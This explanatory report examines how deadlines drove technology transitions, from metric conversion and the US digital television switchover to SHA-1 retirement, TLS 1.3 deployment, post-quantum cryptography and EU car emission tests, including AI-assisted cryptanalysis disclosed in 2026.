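NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) named the wrong units as the root cause but also listed eight contributing causes. Staff had noticed discrepancies in the navigation data for months and reported them only informally. The navigation team was too small, inadequately trained and unfamiliar with the spacecraft. Project teams communicated poorly, and engineers had not tested the ground software properly. In the final week, estimates of the closest approach fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, yet the team did not make another course correction that might have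 saved the mission. In the NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Mars Climate Orbiter team finds likely cause of loss*, the laboratory's director also blamed the failure to spot a "simple error".

The project had already adopted metric units on paper, so a stricter rule about units would not have prevented the loss unless somebody had checked that the software followed it. As long as American engineers use both systems, they must check units wherever one team passes figures to another. These checks, and the occasional accidents when they fail, are legacy costs. We can't tell from one lost spacecraft how much the country pays for them each year, or whether that is more than conversion would cost.

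### Could trade and politics explain the difference?

Australia had stronger reasons to convert than the United States and an easier political path. Exports made up 13 per cent of its economy in 1975, compared with 7 per cent in the United States, and its trading partners were converting too. It had six state governments to coordinate instead of fifty. Its parliamentary system put the same party leaders in charge of government and legislation, and all parties supported the change. Any of these differences might be enough to explain the result, without M-days and sector committees.

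GAO's 1978 study covered three other countries that help to test this explanation.

| Country | Exports as share of gross national product, 1975 | Decision to convert | Metric board first met | Target date | Progress by 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 13% | 1970 | 1970 | 1980 | On schedule |
| Canada | 18% | 1970 | 1972 | 1980 | Under way, but target uncertain |
| New Zealand | 19% | 1969 | 1969 | 1976 | Target met |
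| United Kingdom | 20% | 1965 | 1969 | 1975 | Target missed |
| United States | 7% | None | 1978 | None | Voluntary and patchy |

Britain is the most useful comparison. It depended on trade more than Australia did and also had a parliamentary government, but its metric conversion stalled, so those two conditions were evidently not enough. Britain waited four years to create a metric board, and a clause in its law prevented ministers from banning imperial units in trade. Parliament removed the clause in 1976, but two years later public opposition led the government to abandon plans for compulsory metric sales of loose goods such as fruit and vegetables. Britain had also planned to introduce metric speed limits in 1973, a year before Australia, but its road signs still use miles.

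This weakens the objection but does not fully answer it. GAO considered firm government commitment the most important lesson from all four countries, and commitment depends partly on politics. The Australian Board said that the unanimous Senate report freed it from defending the decision, an advantage the US Board never had. Copying Australia's committees would not have given the United States the same consensus, so the comparison cannot show that the Australian method would have worked there. It better supports the narrower claim that shops and road users need a common date, because that need arose in countries with very different levels of trade.

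### The end of analogue television in the United States

The switch to digital television shows that the American political system could enforce a deadline on households. A digital broadcast sends pictures and sound as coded data, so a station can fit a high-definition programme, or several ordinary ones, into the channel that one analogue programme used. Older sets could not decode the new signal, so a household that relied on an older set and an aerial needed a new set or a converter box. Most homes with cable or satellite were unaffected because their provider handled the conversion.

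From the late 1990s the government lent each full-power station a second channel so that it could broadcast in both analogue and digital. A 1997 law required stations to return one channel by the end of 2006, but allowed an extension in any area where more than 15 per cent of homes could not yet receive digital television. Viewers had little reason to buy expensive digital sets while analogue broadcasts continued, so the exception could have postponed the deadline indefinitely.

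In 2002 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, ordered manufacturers to put digital tuners in new televisions, starting with half of the largest models in July 2004. The electronics industry challenged the order in court and lost. By March 2007 the requirement covered every new set with a tuner. This stopped manufacturers from adding to the number of analog-only televisions, but those already in people's homes still lacked digital tuners.

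Congress replaced the conditional deadline with a fixed one in a law signed in February 2006. It required full-power stations to end analogue broadcasts on 17 February 2009, however many homes were ready. It also provided up to $1.5 billion, funded by the sale of the freed airwaves, to help households buy converter boxes. Each household could request two $40 coupons, which expired after 90 days. The boxes typically cost $40 to $80.

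On 4 January 2009, six weeks before the deadline, the coupon programme reached its limit, and new applicants had to join a waiting list until old coupons expired. After administrative costs, the programme had $1.34 billion for coupons, enough for 33.5 million at a time. The Commerce Department agency in charge had to set aside $40 for every coupon it posted until someone used it or it expired. Much of the money was therefore reserved for coupons that people never used.

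That month the audience-measurement company Nielsen estimated that 6.5 million households, or 5.7 per cent of those with televisions, were completely unready. The incoming Obama administration asked for a delay, and in February Congress moved the deadline to 12 June and added $650 million to the programme. The delay did not help everyone, because stations could still switch early if the FCC allowed it, and 641 of them, more than a third of all full-power stations, had ended analogue service by the end of 17 February.

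By the week of the new deadline, Nielsen's estimate had fallen to 2.8 million households, or 2.5 per cent. The delay and the extra money probably explain part of the drop, though the number was already falling before Congress acted. Some households would have waited until their screens went blank, whatever the date.

In a September 2008 trial, stations in Wilmington, North Carolina, switched off their analogue signals five months early. The trial showed that publicity alone would not prevent problems. Most viewers knew about the change, but many of those who called for help were struggling to set up their converter boxes or could no longer receive a particular channel. The national campaign then gave more attention to aerials and to rescanning for channels.

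The switch freed 108 megahertz of radio spectrum. Congress reserved 24 megahertz for police, fire and other emergency services, and most of the rest went to mobile networks and other commercial users. The main auction, in early 2008, raised about $19 billion, almost nine times the $2.15 billion that Congress eventually made available for the coupon programme. That comparison leaves out what viewers spent on boxes and aerials, and auction prices reflect only what companies would pay, which may differ from the full value to the public. Still, the government had a large financial reason to keep to the deadline, and companies that had bought the airwaves were waiting to use them. The deadline did not apply to low-power stations, the last of which had until July 2021 to switch.

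### What a deadline needs

The authority that sets a date must also be able to enforce it. The FCC licensed television stations and could require them to stop analogue broadcasts without each viewer's agreement. Australian governments controlled the road signs and could decide which scales were legal for trade. The US highway agency, by contrast, depended on Congress for money and authority, and could not keep its deadline after Congress withdrew both.

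A deadline also has to leave time for preparation, and somebody has to do that preparation. Australia rewrote technical standards before industries converted and put up road signs before drivers needed them. The digital tuner rule had a similar purpose, since it took effect while people were still replacing their televisions as usual. The original 2006 television deadline lacked this preparation, and it rewarded delay by allowing extensions where too few people were ready.

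The case for paying people to convert depends on what they stand to lose. New Zealand met its metric target without any financial assistance, and Australia offered only limited help. An old tape measure still works after a country goes metric, and a business can often wait until it needs new equipment. But an analogue television that relies on an aerial stops receiving programmes when the signal ends, and its owner may not have wanted a better picture. Canada recognised a similar problem among mechanics and other employees who had to buy their own tools, and in 1977 it set aside C$40 million to refund half the cost of metric replacements.

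Such payments also have to arrive in time. The US coupon programme's budget would have been enough, given how many coupons went unused, but its accounting rules left applicants waiting as the deadline approached. A government can allow in its budget for the offers it expects to go unclaimed, or provide enough money to cover every outstanding offer until it expires.

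## Web encryption: retiring broken algorithms and blocked protocol versions

Browser makers have no legal power over websites, but between 2013 and 2017 they removed the insecure algorithm SHA-1 from most of the public web by announcing when their browsers would stop accepting it. They had more trouble introducing TLS 1.3, a new version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic, because equipment across the internet broke connections that used it. The same companies are now replacing the encryption that quantum computers could break. That work became more urgent in December 2026, after researchers testing AI models found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use.

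### How SHA-1 protected web certificates

A browser that connects to a bank's website has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site sends a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to an encryption key. A certificate authority, usually a company that verifies who controls a website, signs the file. Each browser relies on a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts.

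The authority runs the certificate through a hash function, which reduces data of any length to a short fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint rather than the certificate itself. A SHA-1 fingerprint has 160 bits. Changing one letter of the certificate produces a completely different fingerprint, so nobody can normally move a signature from one certificate to another.

This protection fails if someone can create a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint. With the right kind of collision, an attacker could impersonate a bank in three steps.

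1. The attacker prepares two certificates with the same fingerprint, one for a harmless site that the attacker owns and one for the bank's site.
2. An authority confirms that the attacker owns the harmless site and signs that certificate.
3. The attacker copies the signature onto the bank's certificate. Browsers accept it because the fingerprint matches.

Researchers used a similar method in 2008 to forge a certificate that relied on MD5, an older hash function.

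Finding a SHA-1 collision, two different files with the same fingerprint, would take about 2^80 computations by trial and error. In 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu published a method that needed about 2^69, roughly 2,000 times fewer but still too many to be practical. In February 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced the first collision, a pair of PDF files, after about 2^63 computations.

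### How a few companies set the date

Certificate authorities were slow to act on the 2005 warning. In 2011 the CA/Browser Forum, an association of authorities and browser makers, recommended using SHA-1 only until most browsers supported its successor, SHA-256, but the authorities kept issuing SHA-1 certificates. *Intent to Deprecate*, a notice from Google's Chrome developers, explained that any authority that refused to issue them would have lost customers to one that did. NIST had told US federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 after 2013, but it had no power over commercial authorities.

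Microsoft set the first firm dates in 2013, when it announced that certificate authorities trusted by Windows could not issue SHA-1 certificates after 1 January 2016, and that Windows would stop accepting such certificates a year later. Mozilla, Apple and Google announced similar plans for their browsers, according to AffirmTrust's *SHA-1 Deprecation 2017*. The CA/Browser Forum then wrote the 2016 date into its own rules, according to Entrust (2015), itself a certificate authority. Chrome also began showing warnings for SHA-1 certificates due to expire after 2015, which gave owners of long-lasting certificates a reason to replace them well before the final date.

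A website that ignored these dates would have lost most of its visitors. The common date also meant that no certificate authority could win customers by continuing to sell SHA-1 certificates. Browser makers could enforce the date with an ordinary software update, without a court order or inspectors. Only a handful of companies had to agree, whereas the move to IPv6 depends on thousands of separate networks.

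In October 2015, researchers announced further progress against SHA-1. Mozilla (2015) and Google (2015) considered bringing the final date forward to 1 July 2016 but stayed close to the original plan. InfoQ (2016) reported that Chrome 56 and Firefox 51, both due in January 2017, would stop trusting SHA-1 certificates from public authorities. AffirmTrust reported that by November 2016 only 2.5 per cent of certificates found online still used SHA-1. Chrome 56 came out nearly 12 years after the first warning about SHA-1 and only about four weeks before Google and CWI published their collision.

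In December 2015 Facebook and Cloudflare warned that the move from SHA-1 to SHA-256 would cut off tens of millions of people, many of them in poorer countries, whose old phones and browsers could not handle SHA-256. Google had also planned to block SHA-1 in the private certificate systems that companies ran for their own staff, but InfoQ reported that Chrome would include a setting to keep it working.

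Card payment terminals were a harder case. Many of them connected to servers whose certificates came from the same public authorities that websites used. Some older terminals accepted only SHA-1, and after January 2016 payment companies could no longer renew those certificates. Early that year Worldpay, a payment processor, asked for an exception to keep thousands of terminals working, and Mozilla reluctantly accepted a small number of new SHA-1 certificates. When other processors made similar requests, browser makers required them to apply in public and had cryptographers check the proposed certificates for signs of a collision attack. These conditions kept the exceptions few and visible. The episode also showed that a browser maker's deadline can affect equipment it cannot update.

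### Why servers and network equipment rejected TLS 1.3

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that keeps web browsing confidential. Browsers and servers support several versions of it. Until TLS 1.3, they negotiated which version to use as follows.

1. The browser's first message gives the newest version that it supports.
2. The server replies with the newest version that both support.
3. If the browser accepts that version, the two continue with it. Otherwise the connection fails.

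A server that supports only TLS 1.2 should respond to a browser offering TLS 1.3 by choosing 1.2. *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, Sullivan's account from Cloudflare, reports that more than 3 per cent of servers disconnected instead when engineers tested an early draft of TLS 1.3. The servers' developers had made a mistake that had no visible effect until a new version existed. *TLS version intolerance* (Taubert, 2016) describes another cause of failure, a network device that could not handle opening messages between 256 and 512 bytes long.

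Browser makers had met the same problem when they introduced TLS 1.2. Users tend to blame the browser when a site stops working, as Ristic (2016) noted, so browser makers did not want to wait for every owner of a faulty server to fix it. They programmed browsers to retry failed connections with progressively older protocol versions. But browsers had no way to distinguish a failure caused by a faulty server from one caused by an attacker, so an attacker on the network could block the first few attempts and force both sides back to SSL 3.0, the predecessor of TLS. In October 2014 Bodo Möller published POODLE, an attack that could reveal encrypted information sent over SSL 3.0. Few connections normally used that version, but the retries made most of the web vulnerable.

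By 2016 Firefox and Chrome had removed the retries, and their makers did not want to bring them back for TLS 1.3. David Benjamin, a Google engineer, proposed leaving the old version field permanently set to TLS 1.2. The browser would list the versions it supported in an extension, an optional part of the message that older servers ignore. This approach worked with most servers.

Google planned to test TLS 1.3 on a share of Chrome users and compare their connections with those of a control group. Its developers said in *Intent to Ship* they could halt the trial and revise the protocol if necessary. When Chrome and Firefox began their trials in February 2017, far more connections failed than expected.

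The cause was middleboxes, devices that companies and network operators place between users and websites to inspect or filter traffic. TLS messages had looked much the same for about 20 years, and some middlebox makers had treated the layout as fixed. TLS 1.3 removed several obsolete fields, and some middleboxes blocked connections that lacked them, even when both the browser and the server worked correctly.

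Kyle Nekritz of Facebook suggested making the new protocol look like the old one to these devices. Engineers put back the obsolete fields, which now did nothing, and made other changes to the opening messages, but kept the security improvements. Chrome, Firefox and Facebook tested the idea in 2017.

| Trial | Failures with TLS 1.2 | Failures with TLS 1.3 as first designed | Failures with TLS 1.3 made to look like 1.2 |
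|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox to Cloudflare, early 2017 | 2.2% | 3.9% | Not tested |
| Chrome to Gmail, early 2017 | 1.7% | 7.7% | Not tested |
| Firefox, later in 2017 | 1.58% | 2.91% | 1.63% |
| Chrome, later in 2017 | 1.4% | Not reported | 1.2% |

The later Firefox trial is the clearest because it compared all three designs, with about 160,000 connection attempts for each. *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment*, by Eric Rescorla of Mozilla (writing as Ekr), reports no significant difference between TLS 1.2 and the disguised version of TLS 1.3. The original TLS 1.3 design failed about 1.3 percentage points more often. That is roughly one extra broken connection in 75, which is a lot for a browser update.

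Estimates of the problem's size varied with who measured it and how. *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues*, a message to the protocol's designers in October 2017, reported extra failures of about 3.4 per cent for Chrome and close to nothing for Facebook. Chrome's early gap of six percentage points therefore does not necessarily represent the whole internet.

The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018 with the changes that made its connections look like TLS 1.2. As a result, every TLS 1.3 connection carries an incorrect version number and fields that have no function. Sullivan judged that future versions could probably never use the original negotiation method again.

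### Why unused parts of a standard stop working

The designers of TLS meant its version number to change, but it changed so rarely that other people built equipment on the assumption that it would not. Engineers call this ossification, and Adam Langley, a cryptographer at Google, compared it to a door hinge that rusts because nobody opens the door.

In *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (RFC 9170, 2021), written for the Internet Architecture Board, Thomson and Pauly argue that good design alone cannot prevent this. Designers can provide an extension point, a place where later engineers may add new values or features, but the only way to be sure that it works is to keep using it. Thomson and Pauly's examples include TLS and parts of IPv4.

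| Part designed to change | How engineers had used it | What happened when they tried something new |
|---|---|---|
| Header fields in email | They added new ones regularly | New fields work, because software ignores those it does not recognise |
| Version number in TLS | They changed it only rarely | Many servers and middleboxes broke the connection |
| Types of server name in TLS | They only ever defined one type | They gave up hope of adding another |
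| Reserved block of IPv4 addresses | They left it without a defined meaning | They brought half of it into use but have not managed to reclaim the other half |

The unused half of that IPv4 block contains about 268 million addresses, which would have been useful during the shortage. Even the version number at the start of every IP packet turned out to be unreliable, so engineers had to label IPv6 packets as a different kind of traffic to run them over Ethernet, the usual technology for local networks.

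One of Thomson and Pauly's examples complicates the argument. The first version of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, required devices to discard any message with an unfamiliar version number. Older devices did this when later versions appeared, even though nobody had regularly used the rule. A very simple rule may therefore keep working without much use. Email headers also show that a clumsy design can last if people use it constantly, so frequency of use seems to matter more than elegance.

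Engineers can imitate protocol changes when real ones are too rare. Benjamin's scheme for doing this is GREASE ("Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility"). The IETF reserved a set of TLS values that it will never give a meaning. A browser picks one at random and adds it to the list of options in its opening message. A correctly built server ignores the value and chooses an option it supports, but a faulty server breaks the connection. Because popular browsers send these values routinely, the faulty server's developers are likely to discover the mistake while still testing the product.

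GREASE tests only whether a server tolerates unknown values, not whether a real new feature would work. It also cannot exercise the old style of TLS version negotiation, because a server has to treat a higher version number as a real offer. It was aimed at servers, so it may miss faults in middleboxes. Sullivan describes a fault that it missed. A security library used in some printers had adopted extension number 40 for an experiment, and TLS 1.3 happened to use the same number for something else. Those printers could ignore random unknown values and still fail when they received 40.

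Thomson and Pauly say that GREASE has found real faults in TLS but that nobody has proved its value for protocols in general. GREASE also depends on participants who tolerate some failures and report them. They recommend other measures alongside it, such as fewer extension points, so that each gets more use, and a clear statement of which parts of a protocol will never change.

Engineers can sometimes restore an extension point after it has stopped working. Some domain name servers rejected the system's extension mechanism, so other software turned it off for those servers. In 2019 the makers and operators of domain name software removed this workaround on an agreed date, known as a flag day. A few servers became unreachable to most users. The change took enormous coordination, and it was possible partly because most of the system already used the extension.

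### Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

Most web encryption has relied on RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms, both of which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Nobody is known to have such a computer, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later if one becomes available. Post-quantum algorithms rely on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. NIST published its first standards for them in 2024, including ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

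NIST has also proposed retiring the old algorithms in two stages, with deprecation after 2030 and a ban after 2035 (Regenscheid, 2026). The weaker forms of RSA would go through both stages, while the stronger forms would go straight to the ban. NIST had earlier expected to ban the weaker forms at the start of 2031, but the plan would now let organisations keep using them while they move to post-quantum signatures (extract reproduced by NAESB, a North American energy standards body). This spares organisations from upgrading to stronger RSA and then replacing it a few years later, but leaves weaker algorithms in use for longer. The plan dates from November 2024, and NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still listed it as a draft in August 2026.

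The US government has set earlier deadlines for its most important systems. An executive order of June 2026 requires high-value and high-impact federal systems to use post-quantum algorithms for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031, according to Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*. The order excludes national security systems, which have their own rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) says that each agency must also name someone to lead the work. The budget office's wider plan for civilian agencies runs in five phases until 2035, according to HSToday's *OMB Issues Federal Roadmap for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*.

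Companies have moved quickly on one part of the transition, post-quantum encryption of web traffic. Cloudflare (2026) reported in April that more than 65 per cent of the human traffic reaching its network used it. Cloudflare had turned the feature on for all its customers' websites in 2022, so most visitors needed only an up-to-date browser. The traffic figure covers one company's network and excludes automated traffic. It also provides little evidence about older machines in factories, hospitals and offices.

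Cloudflare's figure measures protection against eavesdropping. Post-quantum signatures, which are needed to prove a website's identity, are much less common. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes the delay to keys that stay in use for years, certificate systems, and dependence on other companies. The new signatures are also larger. In the NIST figures Regenscheid presents, a signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for a common form of RSA. Opening one web connection usually involves several signatures.

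Cloudflare therefore planned to switch to post-quantum signatures in stages, according to heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029*. It aimed to cover connections to its customers' servers by mid-2026, visitors' connections by mid-2027 and company networks by early 2028, and to finish the whole switch by 2029.

Equipment that nobody can update is a further obstacle. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). For industries that replace equipment slowly, Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* describes a stopgap of sending the equipment's traffic through a separate connection protected by post-quantum encryption. This protects data in transit but leaves the device's own algorithms unchanged. In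 a survey by Entrust, published in *How to Migrate Your Platform for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), only 38 per cent of organisations were actively moving to post-quantum algorithms. Entrust sells products for this purpose, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) advised the owners and suppliers of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. It referred to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that US officials said there was no immediate and widespread threat. New purchases for these systems were already required to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Amazon, Apple, Google and five other technology companies backed the government's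 call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) gave more detail in a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed", but they did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems in several years, but now aimed to finish in the first half of 2027.

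The affected algorithms were as strong in December as they had been the year before, but people's knowledge of them had changed faster than the published timetables allowed for. NIST had based its dates on progress in quantum computing, which outsiders can follow to some extent, whereas a mathematical discovery may come without such warning.

The companies did not say which algorithms they had weakened or by how much. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. It also quotes Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, who inferred from the wording of official statements that the most common elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than expected, and that RSA might still serve as a stopgap. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down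 AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the AI companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

This secrecy is a major difference from SHA-1, whose critics published their attacks so that other cryptographers could check them. Keeping the new findings private may protect users while they upgrade. But most organisations have to take the word of governments and a few companies that upgrading is urgent, and cannot judge for themselves whether 2027 is too early or 2030 too late.

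AI researchers have also tested the replacements. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers used the company's Claude model to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a simplified form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was good because engineers could find bad algorithms before the world adopted them.

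Days before the joint statement, Anthropic published separate papers on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto reports that the papers gave no practical way to break either standard, but that Anthropic was now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Organisations may therefore eventually have to replace the new algorithms too, and a system that can accept only ML-KEM would leave them with the same problem.

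### Designing for replacement, and the danger of too many options

These cases support designing security standards so that engineers can swap an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it, a property called crypto-agility. Whoever decides which algorithms are accepted should announce retirement dates years ahead and be ready to bring them forward if an attack improves. Developers also need to use the mechanism for change regularly, so that faults show up before an emergency. For example, a company could switch a small share of its connections to another algorithm every few months and record what breaks.

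Agility has a serious drawback, because every additional option means more code to write and test, and an attacker needs only one weak option that both sides still accept. POODLE succeeded because browsers and servers kept an obsolete protocol, SSL 3.0, for compatibility. Removing it was slow, and more than 10 per cent of surveyed sites still supported it in late 2017, three years after the attack. Disabling TLS 1.0 in browsers at that time would have cut off around 10 per cent of users, so browser makers could not have responded to an equally serious flaw in TLS 1.0 the way they did to POODLE.

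Some protocol designers prefer to offer no choice of algorithm. WireGuard, a program for secure private connections, has one fixed set of algorithms, which removes the danger of a downgrade. If one of them failed, all users would have to install a new version. This approach suits a company that controls both ends of each connection, but a public website cannot make all its visitors update on the same day.

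TLS 1.3 still lets browsers and servers negotiate which algorithms to use, but its designers cut the dozens of combinations in earlier versions to five. A server that supports TLS 1.3 also marks its reply when it agrees to use an older version. If the browser supports 1.3 too, it can treat the mark as a sign of interference and close the connection. This design fits Langley's advice to "have one joint and keep it well oiled", meaning that a protocol should have a single place for change and use it often.

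Safeguards against forced downgrades reduce the risk during a transition, but the transition still has to be finished. SiliconANGLE, reporting on Cloudflare's plans, explains that adding post-quantum algorithms is not enough, because an attacker may still force a connection back to the old ones until system owners turn them off. Cloudflare is keeping the old algorithms for now, with these safeguards, so that older browsers still work. The web therefore needs a date for turning off the old algorithms as much as it needs one for introducing the new standard.

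A mechanism that lets people update a protocol can also let in harmful changes. The experimental extension that interfered with TLS 1.3 on some printers was called "extended random", and Sullivan notes that researchers had associated it with a suspected NSA backdoor. Being able to replace an algorithm quickly is useful only if independent experts can examine the replacement.

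## Car emission tests: replacing a test that manufacturers had learned to pass

In 2017 the European Union began replacing the laboratory test that determines each new car's official carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions. Under the old test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), official emissions had fallen much faster than emissions on the road. Its replacement, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), is more realistic. But the EU had set its legal limits using the old test, and converting those limits to the new test gave carmakers a reason to report high emissions on it.

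### How carmakers got low results on the NEDC

In an NEDC test, a car ran on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds and instruments analysed the exhaust. The pattern lasted just under 20 minutes and covered about 11 kilometres. It had four identical stretches of slow town driving and one faster stretch that briefly reached 120 kilometres an hour. Acceleration was gentle, and the car stood still for almost a quarter of the time. These fixed conditions made results repeatable, so regulators could compare cars.

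In 2009 the EU used the cycle for mandatory CO2 targets, with penalties for any manufacturer whose new cars exceeded its target on average. *From Laboratory to Road* (2014), a report by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, pointed out that the cycle's designers had not meant it to measure average fuel consumption.

A manufacturer could meet its emissions target by building more efficient cars or by preparing its test cars to emit less during the test. *Ending the cheating and collusion* (2018), by the clean-transport campaign group Transport & Environment, lists methods such as charging the battery beforehand so that the engine did not have to, over-inflating the tyres so that they rolled more easily, and removing parts to save weight. The manufacturer could then declare a figure below the measured one. The difference was typically about 4 per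 cent, according to BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*.

*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), a later edition of the ICCT study, compared official figures with records of actual fuel use. The records covered about 1.3 million cars in eight countries and came from 15 sources, including fuel cards, company fleets, car magazines and websites where drivers log their refuelling. In 2001 cars emitted about 8 per cent more CO2 on the road than in the test. By 2017 the gap was 39 per cent, though it had stopped growing after 2015.

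Over the same period the official average for new cars fell by 30 per cent, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Adding the gap to each figure gives roughly 184 and 165 grams on the road, a fall of only about 10 per cent.

The gap grew in all the samples, including those from company fleets, and not only among drivers who log their fuel, who may not be typical. It also grew in absolute terms, from about 14 to 46 grams per kilometre. Equipment such as heated seats uses a similar amount of fuel in any car, so it adds a larger percentage to a smaller official figure, but that would not by itself explain the absolute growth. The ICCT had also found that the gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, which fits the view that manufacturers prepared each new generation better for the test.

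In the United States, regulators had long allowed independent checks of cars already on the road. Uwe Tietge, quoted in Brave New Europe's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, said the gap had grown much less there and the fuel figures given to American buyers were very accurate on average.

### Volkswagen's illegal software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test from signals such as steering wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges.

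Software of this kind, known as a defeat device, is illegal in the United States and the EU. Much of the growth in the CO2 gap came instead from carmakers exploiting tolerances in a loosely written test. The ICCT said in 2014 that it did not intend its analysis to incriminate carmakers, but Transport & Environment regards some of the test preparation as a clear breach of the rules.

Regulators can stop carmakers from over-inflating tyres by specifying the pressure. But more detailed rules may not stop software that recognises a test, since a more precisely defined test can be easier to recognise. To catch such software, regulators need to test cars in conditions that the manufacturer can't predict.

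### The new laboratory test and the road tests

The WLTP cycle lasts 30 minutes and covers about 23 kilometres, with faster acceleration, less time standing still and a higher top speed than the old test. It also removes many of the old tolerances and accounts for the weight of optional equipment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1153* (2017) required new types of car to use the WLTP from 1 September 2017 and nearly all other new cars to use it from 1 September 2018. Dealers had another year to sell the last cars of discontinued types.

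The European Union added tests of real driving emissions through separate regulations in 2016 and 2017. In these tests, a driver takes the car onto public roads with portable instruments attached to its exhaust. Traffic, weather and route vary, so the test is much harder for a defeat device to detect.

The road tests apply to pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. At first, a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides and still pass, partly to allow for errors in the portable equipment. The EU did not set a road limit for CO2, so a manufacturer's compliance with its CO2 target still depended on laboratory results.

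### Converting the targets from one test to the other

The same car usually has a higher CO2 figure on the WLTP than on the NEDC. For cars sold in 2018, the difference averaged about 21 per cent, according to an ICCT analysis reported by Automotive World. The old limit of 95 grams per kilometre would therefore have been much stricter if applied to WLTP figures. EU law prevented this by requiring targets of "comparable stringency" under both tests, as Oeko-Institut's *Changeover NEDC to WLTP* explains.

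The conversion took four steps.

1. From 2017 to 2020, laboratories increasingly tested cars on the WLTP, but the Commission still judged manufacturers by NEDC figures.
2. To avoid testing every car twice, the Commission supplied a simulation program called CO2MPAS. It used measurements from the WLTP test to calculate what the car would have emitted on the NEDC. A manufacturer could run a physical NEDC test instead, which became known as double testing.
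3. In 2020 each manufacturer had two averages for the same cars, and the ratio between them converted its target. For example, if its cars averaged 95 grams on the NEDC and 115 on the WLTP, an NEDC target of 95 became a WLTP target of 115.
4. From 2021 the Commission judged manufacturers by WLTP figures. The EU defined later targets as percentage cuts from the 2021 fleet target, starting with 15 per cent in 2025, as the law published by the European Union (2025) specifies.

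The ratio in step 3 gave manufacturers a reason to seek low results on the NEDC, which helped them meet their existing targets, and high results on the WLTP, which made their future targets easier to meet. Double testing let them prepare a car differently for each test. Transport & Environment expected most companies to choose double testing because, in a small sample of 24 versions of five models, CO2MPAS gave NEDC figures 11 per cent higher on average than physical tests had.

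The Commission's 2017 rules addressed only half of this problem. They provided for random physical tests to catch NEDC figures that were too low. If the error in any group of similar cars exceeded 4 per cent, the Commission would raise the manufacturer's average. The rules had no equivalent penalty for WLTP figures that were too high, perhaps because carmakers had always wanted low ones.

Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* gives the example of a car that would emit 100 grams per kilometre in a properly run WLTP test. Unfair test settings add 5 per cent, and the manufacturer then declares a value 4.5 per cent above the measured one. The table extends this example to the 2025 target.

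| | Proper test | Unfair settings only | Unfair settings and a high declared value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, grams per kilometre | 100 | 105 | 109.7 |
| Target after a 15% cut | 85 | 89.3 | 93.3 |
| Real cut needed from 100 grams | 15% | 10.8% | 6.7% |

A manufacturer that used both methods could therefore have met the target with less than half the intended improvement by testing its cars properly in 2025.

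### Evidence of inflated results and the Commission's response

In July 2018 the Commission's Joint Research Centre reported on 114 sets of test data. Declared WLTP values were 4.5 per cent higher than measured ones on average, and up to 13 per cent higher in individual cases. The Commission also found some evidence that manufacturers had configured cars to emit more on the WLTP and less on the NEDC. *Fake emissions tests cheat consumers and the environment* (2018), by the UK government's advisers on the Climate Change Committee, reports that some cars started the test with depleted batteries, ran in inefficient gears, or had the system that stops the engine at a standstill switched off. Manufacturers denied any trickery, according to Müller's *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (2018).

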